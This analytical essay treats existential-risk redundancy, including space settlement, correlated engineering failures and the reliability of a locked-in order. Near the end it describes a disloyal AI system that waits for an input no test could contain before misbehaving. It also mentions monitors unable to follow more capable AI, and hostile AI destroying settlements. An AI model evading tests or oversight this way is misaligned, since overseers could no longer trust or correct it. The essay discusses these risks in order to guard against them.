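The argument draws on ecology. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Anders Sandberg's example of butterflies that fly poorly and live in small groups in separate meadows. A squall or a plant disease can wipe out any one group, and if the groups never mixed, the species would disappear one meadow at a time. But occasionally the wind carries a butterfly to an empty meadow, where it starts a new group. Ecologists call such a set of linked populations a metapopulation. It can last far longer than any of its parts if resettlement keeps up with local extinction.

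Finnish researchers have tracked the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly, in the Åland Islands since 1993. It has about 4,000 suitable meadows there and occupies around a fifth of them in any year, according to *Demography and environment modulate the effects of genetic diversity on extinction risk*, and few local populations last more than a couple of years. Having many meadows does not guarantee long-term persistence. Hanski, Schulz and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological and genetic basis of metapopulation persistence of the Glanville fritillary butterfly*, grouped the meadows into 125 networks and found that 74% fell below the threshold for it.

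### Why survival time grows so fast

Sandberg applies the idea to civilizations in a book manuscript, *Grand Futures*. According to *Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, the manuscript uses a simple birth–death model, in which the number of civilizations rises when settlers found one and falls when one dies. With fairly reasonable founding and death rates, the yearly risk of losing all of them becomes small enough for humanity to last on cosmic timescales, even if each one is fragile. The model assumes that the civilizations face fully independent risks.

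A basic model of this kind has three terms:

- The local extinction rate, μ, is the chance per year that a living settlement dies.
- The resettlement rate, λ, is the number of expeditions that each living settlement sends out per year.
- N is the number of sites that can hold a settlement.

Suppose each expedition goes to one of the other sites at random and succeeds only if that site is empty. When n of the N sites are occupied, losses occur at a rate of μn per year and resettlements at λn(N − n)/(N − 1).

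The table assumes that a settlement lasts 1,000 years on average and sends out an expedition every 200 years, so λ is five times μ. All the sites start occupied. The last column adds a shock that destroys every settlement simultaneously and occurs on average once in a million years.

| Sites | Average survival without resettlement | With resettlement | With resettlement and the shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
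| 1 | 1,000 years | 1,000 years | 1,000 years |
| 2 | 1,500 years | 4,000 years | 4,000 years |
| 5 | 2,300 years | 42,000 years | 40,000 years |
| 10 | 2,900 years | 1.8 million years | 640,000 years |
| 20 | 3,600 years | 4.1 billion years | just under 1 million years |

With 20 sites, about 16 are usually occupied. The civilization dies out only if it keeps losing settlements faster than it replaces them until none remain, and replacement gets easier as more sites fall empty. Even a single remaining settlement is five times as likely to found a second as to die first. Each extra site lengthens the run of bad luck needed for extinction and, when N is large, multiplies the expected survival time by about (λ/μ)e^(μ/λ − 1), which is 2.2 here.

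The benefit depends heavily on how far λ exceeds μ. If λ were only 1.2 times μ, each extra site would add about 1.6% to the expected survival time. If λ were below μ, the settlements would dwindle however many there were at the start. A model of interstellar expansion in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) has a similar threshold. If colonies die too young, the civilization dies out before it can fill the available space.

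The model also treats a settlement as either alive or dead, which oversimplifies even butterfly populations. Eriksson (2011), in *Metapopulation dynamics on the brink of extinction*, found that the number of occupied patches describes a large metapopulation near extinction well only if local populations grow quickly and can become large. A half-empty colony on Mars might count as alive in the model but be unable to send people to other settlements.

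Sandberg has some evidence for a constant local extinction rate. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, he said that when he fitted curves to the lifespans of past civilizations, the best fit was a risk of collapse that did not rise with age. He therefore attributes collapse more to bad luck than to decay, and recommends "backup civilisations" that can resettle a lost region. His result conflicts with the study Hanson cites on the decay of ancient states. Ancient civilizations also seldom lost all their people when they fell, so these records are a weak guide to how often a settlement would die out.

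### A ceiling that more settlements cannot raise

Shocks that destroy every settlement set a minimum failure rate, as in the beta-factor model. If they arrive at rate c, expected survival time cannot exceed 1/c, the average wait for the first one. If independent losses alone would end the civilization after τ years on average, expected survival time under both dangers is roughly 1/(c + 1/τ). In the example, doubling the number of sites from 10 to 20 multiplies expected survival time by more than 2,000 when only independent losses occur, but by less than two when shared shocks are included.

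Shared troubles do less harm when they spare some settlements. Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010), in *Stochastic models of population extinction*, review the equivalent mathematics for animals in a single population. If the animals die independently, expected survival time grows exponentially with the population size the environment can support. If strong random changes in the environment affect all of them, it grows only as a power of that size, so doubling the size multiplies survival time by a fixed factor. If bad conditions last long enough, the risk of extinction stops depending on size. Ovaskainen and Meerson caution that the power law is firmly established only for populations near the extinction threshold. In simulations with the same average population, *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (2017) found that sudden catastrophes drove populations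 extinct sooner than ordinary environmental fluctuations did.

The Åland butterflies suffered such a shock in the summer of 2018, when a severe drought covered the islands. That autumn's survey found 91 nests, compared with 2,750 in an average year, according to van Bergen, Dallas and colleagues in *The effect of summer drought on the predictability of local extinctions*. Only 54 meadows were still occupied, and the butterflies had colonized just one new meadow. The drought therefore hurt both the existing populations and their ability to resettle empty meadows. Meadow size and other factors that usually predict which populations will die out were also less informative that year.

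In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord accepts that a growing number of settlements could give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but only against risks that strike each settlement independently. He thinks disease, war, tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values are somewhat correlated between planets, and that a few dangers would probably reach every planet if they reached one. Ord concludes that space settlement would help but would not be enough.

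The same distinction matters in a dispute about how much the distant future should count in present decisions. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of extinction risk tend to weaken the case for reducing it, because a civilization that faces high risk every century probably has a short future whatever anyone does about one danger. The case recovers if the risk will soon fall sharply and stay low, and some writers expect space settlement to bring this about. A commenter on the paper found it strange to hold the risk constant, since 10²⁰ people should be harder to wipe out than 10¹⁰. Arepo, in *an improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes*, likewise suggests assuming that the risk to humanity falls as settlements multiply. Both are right about independent local disasters, but more people or settlements would not lower c, so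 the dispute depends on which dangers belong in c.

### Which disasters distance keeps apart

Distance helps most clearly against asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes, because each damages only one planet. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists them among the dangers a civilization escapes by living on more than one world. The second settlement must be able to feed and repair itself, or it will die when supplies from Earth stop. One reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum post that criticizes Thorstad, thought a less independent colony could still help if it outlasted the disaster and its people could return to Earth.

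Settlements on Earth may be a cheaper way to protect against some of these risks than settlements on another planet. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* recommends starting from a particular danger and asking what would keep it from reaching everyone. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war all threaten food supplies by blocking sunlight, so a city on Earth that could grow food without the sun might survive all three. Ord similarly suggests that a self-sustaining settlement in Antarctica might reduce these risks about as much as one in space, at much lower cost.

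Sources disagree about how well separate settlements would protect against nuclear war. Fallout and smoke would stay on one planet, but the fighting could spread to others. The political scientist Daniel Deudney warns that a settled solar system would be "like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". *Space settlement and the time of perils* replies that long journeys give a target time to prepare, and that distant societies, like Bolivia and Bhutan, have little to fight over. Lasers would cross the distance at the speed of light, but a reader cited an estimate that their effective range against a target able to react is about one light-second, which is less than the distance to the Moon. On this evidence, distance protects settlements fairly well from an accidental or local war, but less reliably from a deliberate campaign to destroy them.

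Intent also matters for engineered pandemics. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may never leave Earth, but Thorstad doubts that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen would be unable to carry it to another planet. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* says separation should help against both natural and engineered diseases, and gives the example of a hypothetical city that strictly limits visitors and imported goods and earns its income from something like software.

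Most of these writers expect distance to offer little protection against hostile AI. Ord considers the danger almost completely correlated across planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* objects that an AI sent by radio needs someone to receive it, and that some settlements would refuse contact, perhaps using their own AI to block incoming messages. Readers answered that a hostile AI could send armed probes instead. A present-day spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years, and settlements on harsher worlds would be easier to destroy than Earth. The post's author doubted that an AI would bother to attack a hermit colony, but an AI that wanted every available resource would have a reason to.

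Ideas and software can spread between settlements in space as easily as a faulty update spreads on Earth. In another 80,000 Hours interview, Sandberg contrasts local disasters with things that copy themselves, including computer viruses, organisms, AI systems and perhaps ideas that spread from mind to mind. Ord counts tyranny and bad values among the correlated risks, whereas *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* lists lasting totalitarianism among the risks that separation is likely to reduce. Both can be true, because a distant settlement might resist conquest by a tyrant but still adopt the same ideology from the tyrant's broadcasts. A locked-in order could not treat shared ideas only as a threat, since it would need its settlements to hold the same values.

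Vacuum collapse is the least disputed example of a risk that separate settlements would not protect against. It is a hypothetical change in the laws of physics that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. Even the writers most hopeful about settlement accept that distance would not stop it.

Some dangers also grow with the number of settlements. Sandberg and Armstrong mention that a large collection of backups might become a tempting target for terrorists. A reader of *Space settlement and the time of perils* argued that every new colony is another place where someone might build a weapon that could destroy all the others, such as self-replicating machines. Suppose each settlement has a 1 in 100 million chance per year of doing so. Twenty settlements of the kind in the table would last about five million years on average, but a thousand would last about 100,000. The author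 replied that defenders usually have the advantage, especially over interstellar distances. If that is true of every such weapon, the chance per settlement could be far smaller.

### Contact that rescues and contact that infects

Resettlement requires travel between settlements, and travel can carry disease, weapons and hostile software. In ecology, *Metapopulation dynamics in a changing climate* (Kahilainen, van Nouhuys et al., 2018) lists more movement between separate populations as one of three main causes that can make them rise and fall together, along with shared weather and shared predators or parasites. The Åland butterfly populations became more synchronized between 1993 and 2015. Movement did not seem to be the cause, since indicators of movement showed no increase. Weather across the islands became more uniform over the same period, but the statistical link between weather and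 butterfly synchrony was weak once the researchers removed the effects of time and distance.

Complete isolation protects settlements against anything that has to travel between them, but it also prevents survivors from resettling a place where everyone has died. Without resettlement, 20 settlements last only 3,600 years on average, and each doubling of their number adds only about 700 years (second column of the table). The same problem defeats a plan to use the expansion of the universe, which will eventually carry some regions permanently out of one another's reach. Ord notes that this separation will take about 100 billion years, and that nobody could then resettle a dead region from a living one. Each region would have to keep itself alive, perhaps by having many settlements of its own.

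*Space settlement and the time of perils* proposes that only some settlements cut themselves off, for religious reasons or out of fear of what contact might bring. If there were enough settlements, a small isolated minority could keep humanity from going extinct in a disaster that killed everyone else. The post concedes that the isolation would be imperfect, since even totalitarian states failed to keep out foreign radio. It also suggests that some settlements might survive for a long time after giving up modern technology. A reader pointed out that people on most worlds would need advanced technology just to stay alive, and might depend on Earth for manufactured goods.

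Settlements can also be built to survive different disasters. *Mitigating x-risk through modularity* treats each danger as a filter, and no single settlement has to pass through all of them. A city with closed borders might survive a pandemic, and one with sunless farms might survive a volcanic winter. This works only if the survivors of one disaster have time to rebuild the other settlements before another disaster strikes.

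A surviving settlement can send people to resettle a dead one without letting anyone in, which closes the most direct route for a threat to reach the survivors. But whatever killed the last inhabitants may still be there, and the survivors cannot safely accept reports from the settlers until they know what it was.

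## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies a locked-in order could use

The table compares how often copies failed together in each case with how often they would have done so if their failures were independent.

| Case | What was copied | What stayed shared | Joint failures, relative to independence | What reduced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's quantum memories | One value across 25 qubits | The chip and the radiation that strikes it | About 10 times | New chips with gap engineering lowered the floor about 10,000 times |
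| Diesel generators at nuclear plants | Four generators | Site, procedures and maintenance | About 100,000 times | Probably separation, varied equipment and staggered testing; the shared fraction halved |
| Google's storage servers | Three copies of each file | Racks, power and upgrades | About 200 times | Copies in a second data center |
| Ariane 5 and CrowdStrike | Guidance units; security software | Code and data | No measured rate; both guidance units and 8.5 million computers failed | Staged rollout, at CrowdStrike |
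| Programs written from one specification | Three programs that vote | Specification, hard inputs and misconceptions | About 40 times for students' programs, 400 for AI agents' | Careful management of the specification |
| Panels of language models | Nine judges | Training | More than 50 times, for items that all nine got wrong | Mixing model families, slightly |
| Space settlements (model only) | Twenty settlements | Disasters that reach all of them | Extinction about 4,000 times sooner | Distance, against local disasters |

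The multiplier grows with the number of copies, as it did for Google's stored files, because each added copy reduces the failure risk predicted by assuming independence much more than it reduces the shared risk. A larger multiplier therefore does not mean a more dangerous case. Independence was a good approximation only while ordinary failures were more common than shared ones.

Engineers could find physical causes and often remove them, because such causes leave distinctive traces. Binney (2026), in *Distinguishing types of correlated errors in superconducting qubits*, measured two kinds of correlated error in one device and linked one to radiation and the other to vibrations from the machine that cools the qubits. The two differed in timing, location and frequency pattern. Gap engineering reduced both, although its designers had aimed it at radiation. Kurilovich's team at Google produced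 a fault on purpose. Lowering every qubit's frequency by 1 megahertz raised the chance of a detected error by 17% with the original circuit and by 2% after the team changed it.

Faults from shared specifications and shared training are harder to detect because they make the copies agree. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an average of 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. These faults are also harder to remove, because programmers have to correct misconceptions one at a time and cannot tell how many remain. A thinner film, by contrast, protects a qubit from every later particle.

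### Remedies for an order that resists change

Removing a shared cause had the largest effect in the table, and a locked-in order could do this best before the lock-in became irreversible. Forethought points out that an institution need not be perfectly stable from the start. It could secure itself for a few decades, then for a few centuries, and learn from its failures while it could still recover from them.

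Testing has diminishing returns, however. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analyzes test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. By the 130th, it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each further improvement takes proportionally longer. Even if the ratio stayed at 70, reaching an average of a million years between failures would take 70 million years of testing.

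Design diversity is useful for hardware and for much of the software. An order could buy chips from different makers, power its sites in different ways and have AI coding agents write several versions of its maintenance programs. But uniformity also has advantages. Forethought argues that self-copying software faults, the digital counterpart of natural viruses, could hardly evolve in an order that corrects every copying error, because evolution needs variation. That is a good argument about accidental viruses, but a deliberately designed virus needs no variation and could exploit the same weakness in every identical copy.

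An order that expects to last a million years could also test each update at one site for a century before passing it on, and keep a few sites a thousand years behind the rest. Most faults would then appear while older versions were still running elsewhere. But such an order would be slow to close security holes, and CrowdStrike had exempted its data updates from staging because they needed to go out quickly. An emergency channel would speed up urgent fixes, but it could also carry a mistake to every site at once.

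Repair helps only if a shared cause stops before it reaches the last copy, or spreads more slowly than the repairs. CrowdStrike distributed its faulty update for 78 minutes, and its customers took ten days to restore 99% of their machines. Computers that were switched off escaped, and an order could imitate this by keeping some sites dormant and activating them in turn. Repair also requires someone to notice the damage. A destroyed archive is obvious, but if the judges at every site have drifted in the same direction, a repair crew can detect the drift only by comparing them with a sealed early copy.

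Halting change altogether prevents faulty updates. It also preserves the evidence of reliability a program has accumulated, provided its surroundings stay the same. Littlewood and Strigini note that fixing one fault can introduce another, so people can regain confidence in a repaired program only by running it for a long time without failure.

But halting change leaves old faults in place, including some that very rarely cause errors. In data Littlewood and Strigini cite on several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A site that ran such software unchanged for a million years would have about 200 errors from each of those faults. Redundancy could handle these errors if they occurred at different sites at different times, but not if an unusual date or a solar storm triggered the same fault everywhere at once.

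An order that halts change also stops improving its defenses. Forethought acknowledges that AI systems assigned to monitor others might not understand what a much more capable system was doing. An order that kept older AI for its stable goals might therefore have to stop everyone else from building anything better. A world government could perhaps enforce such a ban on Earth, but it would have to face an unfamiliar natural threat or an alien civilization with only the tools it had when it halted change.

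### Values that have to be the same everywhere

Most parts of a locked-in order can vary from site to site. The hardware and code can come from separate makers, and the judges can reason in different ways. For example, one judge might be an emulated human brain and another an AI system trained from scratch. But every site must have the same founding values, because the order exists to prevent sites from pursuing different aims. An error in the statement of those values would therefore appear at every site, so its common-cause fraction is 1 by design.

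Suppose that each of nine judges independently misreads the founders' statement in one case in a hundred, and that the statement itself gives the wrong answer in one case in 10,000. A majority would misread a sound statement only about once in 80 million cases. The panel would still be wrong about once in 10,000 cases, because judges who read a mistaken statement correctly will apply the mistake. Adding judges, or making them more varied, would not change this.

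Errors of interpretation are easier to reduce than errors in the statement, and Forethought considers two ways to prevent them. The AI systems that check others could each understand the values and compare the others' goals with them, or they could check only that the others intend to follow a central interpreter. Forethought prefers the central interpreter, which lets the institution devote substantial resources to getting one interpretation right. A system loyal to the interpreter will ask it for guidance in unfamiliar cases. A central interpreter also avoids the danger that separately held values will diverge, "perhaps resulting in conflict that causes much bigger problems".

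Forethought suggests having several interpreters settle their disagreements before sites act on a ruling. This should expose ambiguities but not a misreading the interpreters all share, and every site will follow the ruling they settle on. The order could limit the damage by letting sites act on different rulings, but that risks the conflict Forethought warns about.

A possible compromise is to stage rulings like software updates, so that one region adopts a new ruling while the others keep the old one for a time. Knowing when to halt the rollout would be difficult, because a misreading of the values, unlike a crashed computer, may look like a success to everyone who has accepted it. The regions that still follow the old ruling would have to judge the result, and they might object to a correct ruling simply because it was new.

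If the order spread far into space, distance would partly separate its settlements. Those in neighboring solar systems could consult each other with a few years' delay, but those in remote galaxies could not usefully do so. Forethought proposes that each expedition carry the same stored values and a procedure, fixed in advance, for settling differences if two branches meet again. The procedure would itself be a shared point of failure, but it could be much simpler than the values and so easier to check thoroughly before departure.

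A defender can fairly reply that a mistake in the values need not make an order unstable. If the founders wrote down something other than what they meant, an order that followed the written version for a million years would still be locked in. Forethought even suggests that an incoherent set of values could remain stable if the institution prevented anyone from making philosophical progress. The mistake would still matter greatly to the founders and to anyone living under the order.

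This reply fails for mistakes that threaten the order's survival. Forethought's plan for surviving years of darkness after an asteroid impact relies on nuclear power or stored energy. If the founders had banned nuclear power without exception and the stored energy ran out, every site would shut down for the same reason, no matter how far apart the sites were or how different their machines. Such a rule might cause no harm for a very long time before it became fatal.

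### How long a clean record would have to be

Before committing to such an order, its builders would want to know that its failure floor was low enough. The most direct evidence would be a long period without a shared failure. If such a failure has a yearly probability p, the chance of T clean years is (1 − p)ᵀ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/T, so T clean years can show, at 95% confidence, only that the yearly probability is below about 3/T. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies this "rule of three" to tests of laser-based object detectors, stresses that the rule gives only a minimum test length, because a single failure during the test makes the required test longer.

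By this rule, demonstrating the floor that a million-year order needs, about one in ten million per year, would take 30 million clean years.

Running more copies would not shorten the wait. If a thousand copies ran for a thousand years without failing, they would provide a million copy-years of evidence about faults that strike copies separately, enough to show that such faults occur less than about 3 times per million copy-years. But an event that strikes all the copies together would have had only a thousand years in which to happen, so its rate could still be as high as 3 per thousand years. At that rate, the order would last about 330 years on average.

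Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, described the same problem for computers that control aircraft and reactors. Suppose a system must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets that standard will fail about once in 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even testing 10,000 systems at once would take 114 years on average to produce the first failure, and a statistically sound test would take about three times as long.

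Designers hoped to avoid such tests by measuring each version of a program separately and multiplying the failure rates. Butler and Finelli showed that this could badly mislead them. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they really fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often, a hundred-year test will still probably reveal no joint failures, and so would appear to support independence.

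An experiment can measure joint failures only if they are fairly common, in which case the system is not reliable enough for the most critical uses. Butler and Finelli concluded that experiments can refute independence but can never confirm it at very low failure rates. Testing is practical for lower reliability targets. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 10,000 to 100,000 trial runs can give 99% confidence that a reactor protection system fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

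Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit with Bayesian methods, which start from a prior opinion and revise it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t₀ years without failing has a chance of

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of lasting another t years. A thousand clean years would give an order an even chance of another thousand, but only about a 0.1% chance of another million. Raising that chance to 90% would take nine million clean years. Someone who already had strong reasons to expect a low failure rate would need a shorter record, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those reasons.

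### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered how far to trust such reasons. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

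If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance if it is, then the chance of both is one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

A flaw in the report is more likely to mean that it underestimated the risk than that it overestimated it, because when the stated risk is almost zero, nearly any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to themselves. Even if there were a 90% chance that people should take the report at face value, the remaining 10% would raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

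A one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. One safety analysis for the RHIC, a particle collider in New York State, put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%.

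The collider's safety case was flawed because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, when observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion still held.

The same reasoning applies to the billion-year calculation for five storage sites, which put the chance of losing everything at 0.04%. If there is a 1% chance that the sites share an overlooked weakness that would certainly destroy them all, the total risk is slightly over 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

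This doubt limits how sure anyone can be that the order will last, but it does not make the order end sooner. If the sites really are independent, they will survive even if their builders were uncertain. Forethought's main claims are compatible with this doubt because they concern only what is probably feasible, but a figure such as 99.96% is not.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, applied similar arithmetic to new aircraft. If 90% of certified models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10% have a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000. Strigini suggested adding a backup claim, a weaker limit that holds even if the main claim is wrong. With a reliable backup limit of one in 10,000, the passenger's risk would be at most about one in 100,000. Years of safe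 flights then add reassurance. Airlines can ground a model that proves dangerous, but a locked-in order would have to gain its experience before giving up the ability to change course.

Several independent arguments can also reduce the doubt. A 2008 study argued that any microscopic black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate immediately. Any that did not evaporate could be dangerous only if they shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics makes unlikely. Even then, any that could consume the Earth within its natural lifetime would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The danger would be real only if all three arguments failed. But arguments, like copies, can fail together if they rely on the same mistaken theory. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and setting up a "red team" to try to show that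 the risk is real.

They also recommend checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. The five-site calculation can be checked this way. If each site independently has a 0.001 chance of being lost on any given day, two sites should be lost on the same day about once in 270 years, and three about once in 270,000 years. Losing three sites on one day within the first few centuries would be strong evidence of a shared cause, and two sites would remain to rebuild from. The check would give no warning of an event that destroyed all five at once.

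### Evidence that waiting cannot supply

Butler and Finelli's limit applies to people who watch a system from outside and count its failures. Engineers who understand how a failure happens can test the mechanism directly instead of waiting for a failure. In *On-Demand Correlated Errors in Superconducting Qubits from a Particle Accelerator* (2026), McJunkin, Hunt and colleagues fired electrons at a chip of superconducting qubits. Each electron deposited about as much energy as a muon, a cosmic-ray particle that is unusually hard to shield against. They recorded 831 strikes, each at a known time, in about 7.4 minutes, whereas collecting enough data from natural radiation takes hours, days or weeks. By combining data from many strikes, they could also measure weaker effects that are hard to detect using natural radiation.

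This is the best answer to the claim that nobody can learn about rare shared failures in time, but it works only for causes someone has already identified. For example, nobody at Google could have designed a test for the frequency shifts before gap engineering removed the stronger errors that hid them.

The geological record also provides evidence about natural disasters, and it covers a far longer period than any test. Forethought notes that the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and that its worldwide damage came mainly through the atmosphere. If no natural event in that time would have destroyed every site of a well-prepared order, the rule of three gives a rate of at most 3 in 100 million per year, or about a 3% risk over a million years. Tegmark and Bostrom's point about surviving observers weakens this evidence, since humans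 could not have found a record of an event that would have prevented their own evolution. It is still much better than the evidence for software or AI systems, which have existed for less than a century.

Mathematical proof can cover cases that no test reaches. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini argued that proofs should count as evidence that a program has no faults, not as evidence for a particular failure rate. That would suit a locked-in order, because a program without faults is as safe in its millionth year as in its first. But a proof shows only that the program matches a formal description, which may leave out something important about the world. The builders would first have to write such a description of the founding values, and the proof would not show whether they had written what they meant. Littlewood and Strigini also complained that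 nobody was recording how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

Simulation is the closest thing to a stress test for values. Forethought proposes putting copies of each AI system through many artificial crises before trusting it with real ones. It acknowledges that testers could not produce every input. Some would take too long to simulate, such as the experience of a very long career. Others are easy to recognize but hard to create, such as the prime factors of an enormous number. A disloyal system could wait for such an input before misbehaving, because the input could not be part of a test. Forethought suggests supervising a system whenever it meets such an input and examining its internal workings for signs of disloyalty.

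In principle, simulated time could satisfy the rule of three. A thousand simulations of the whole order, each running a thousand times faster than real time, would produce 30 million years of records in 30 years. But they would all share one simulator, and if its designers had overlooked a cause of failure, that cause would be missing from every run. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 2011 about cheap computer testing, where the doubt shifts from whether the test is long enough to whether the test equipment can be trusted.

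*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) calculated how much correlation between tests matters to an assessor who starts out 70% confident that a reactor protection system has no faults. Each successful test raises the assessor's confidence that the system meets its safety target, but that confidence levels off below certainty no matter how many tests follow, because the tests might be so closely correlated that a thousand successes provide no more evidence than one.
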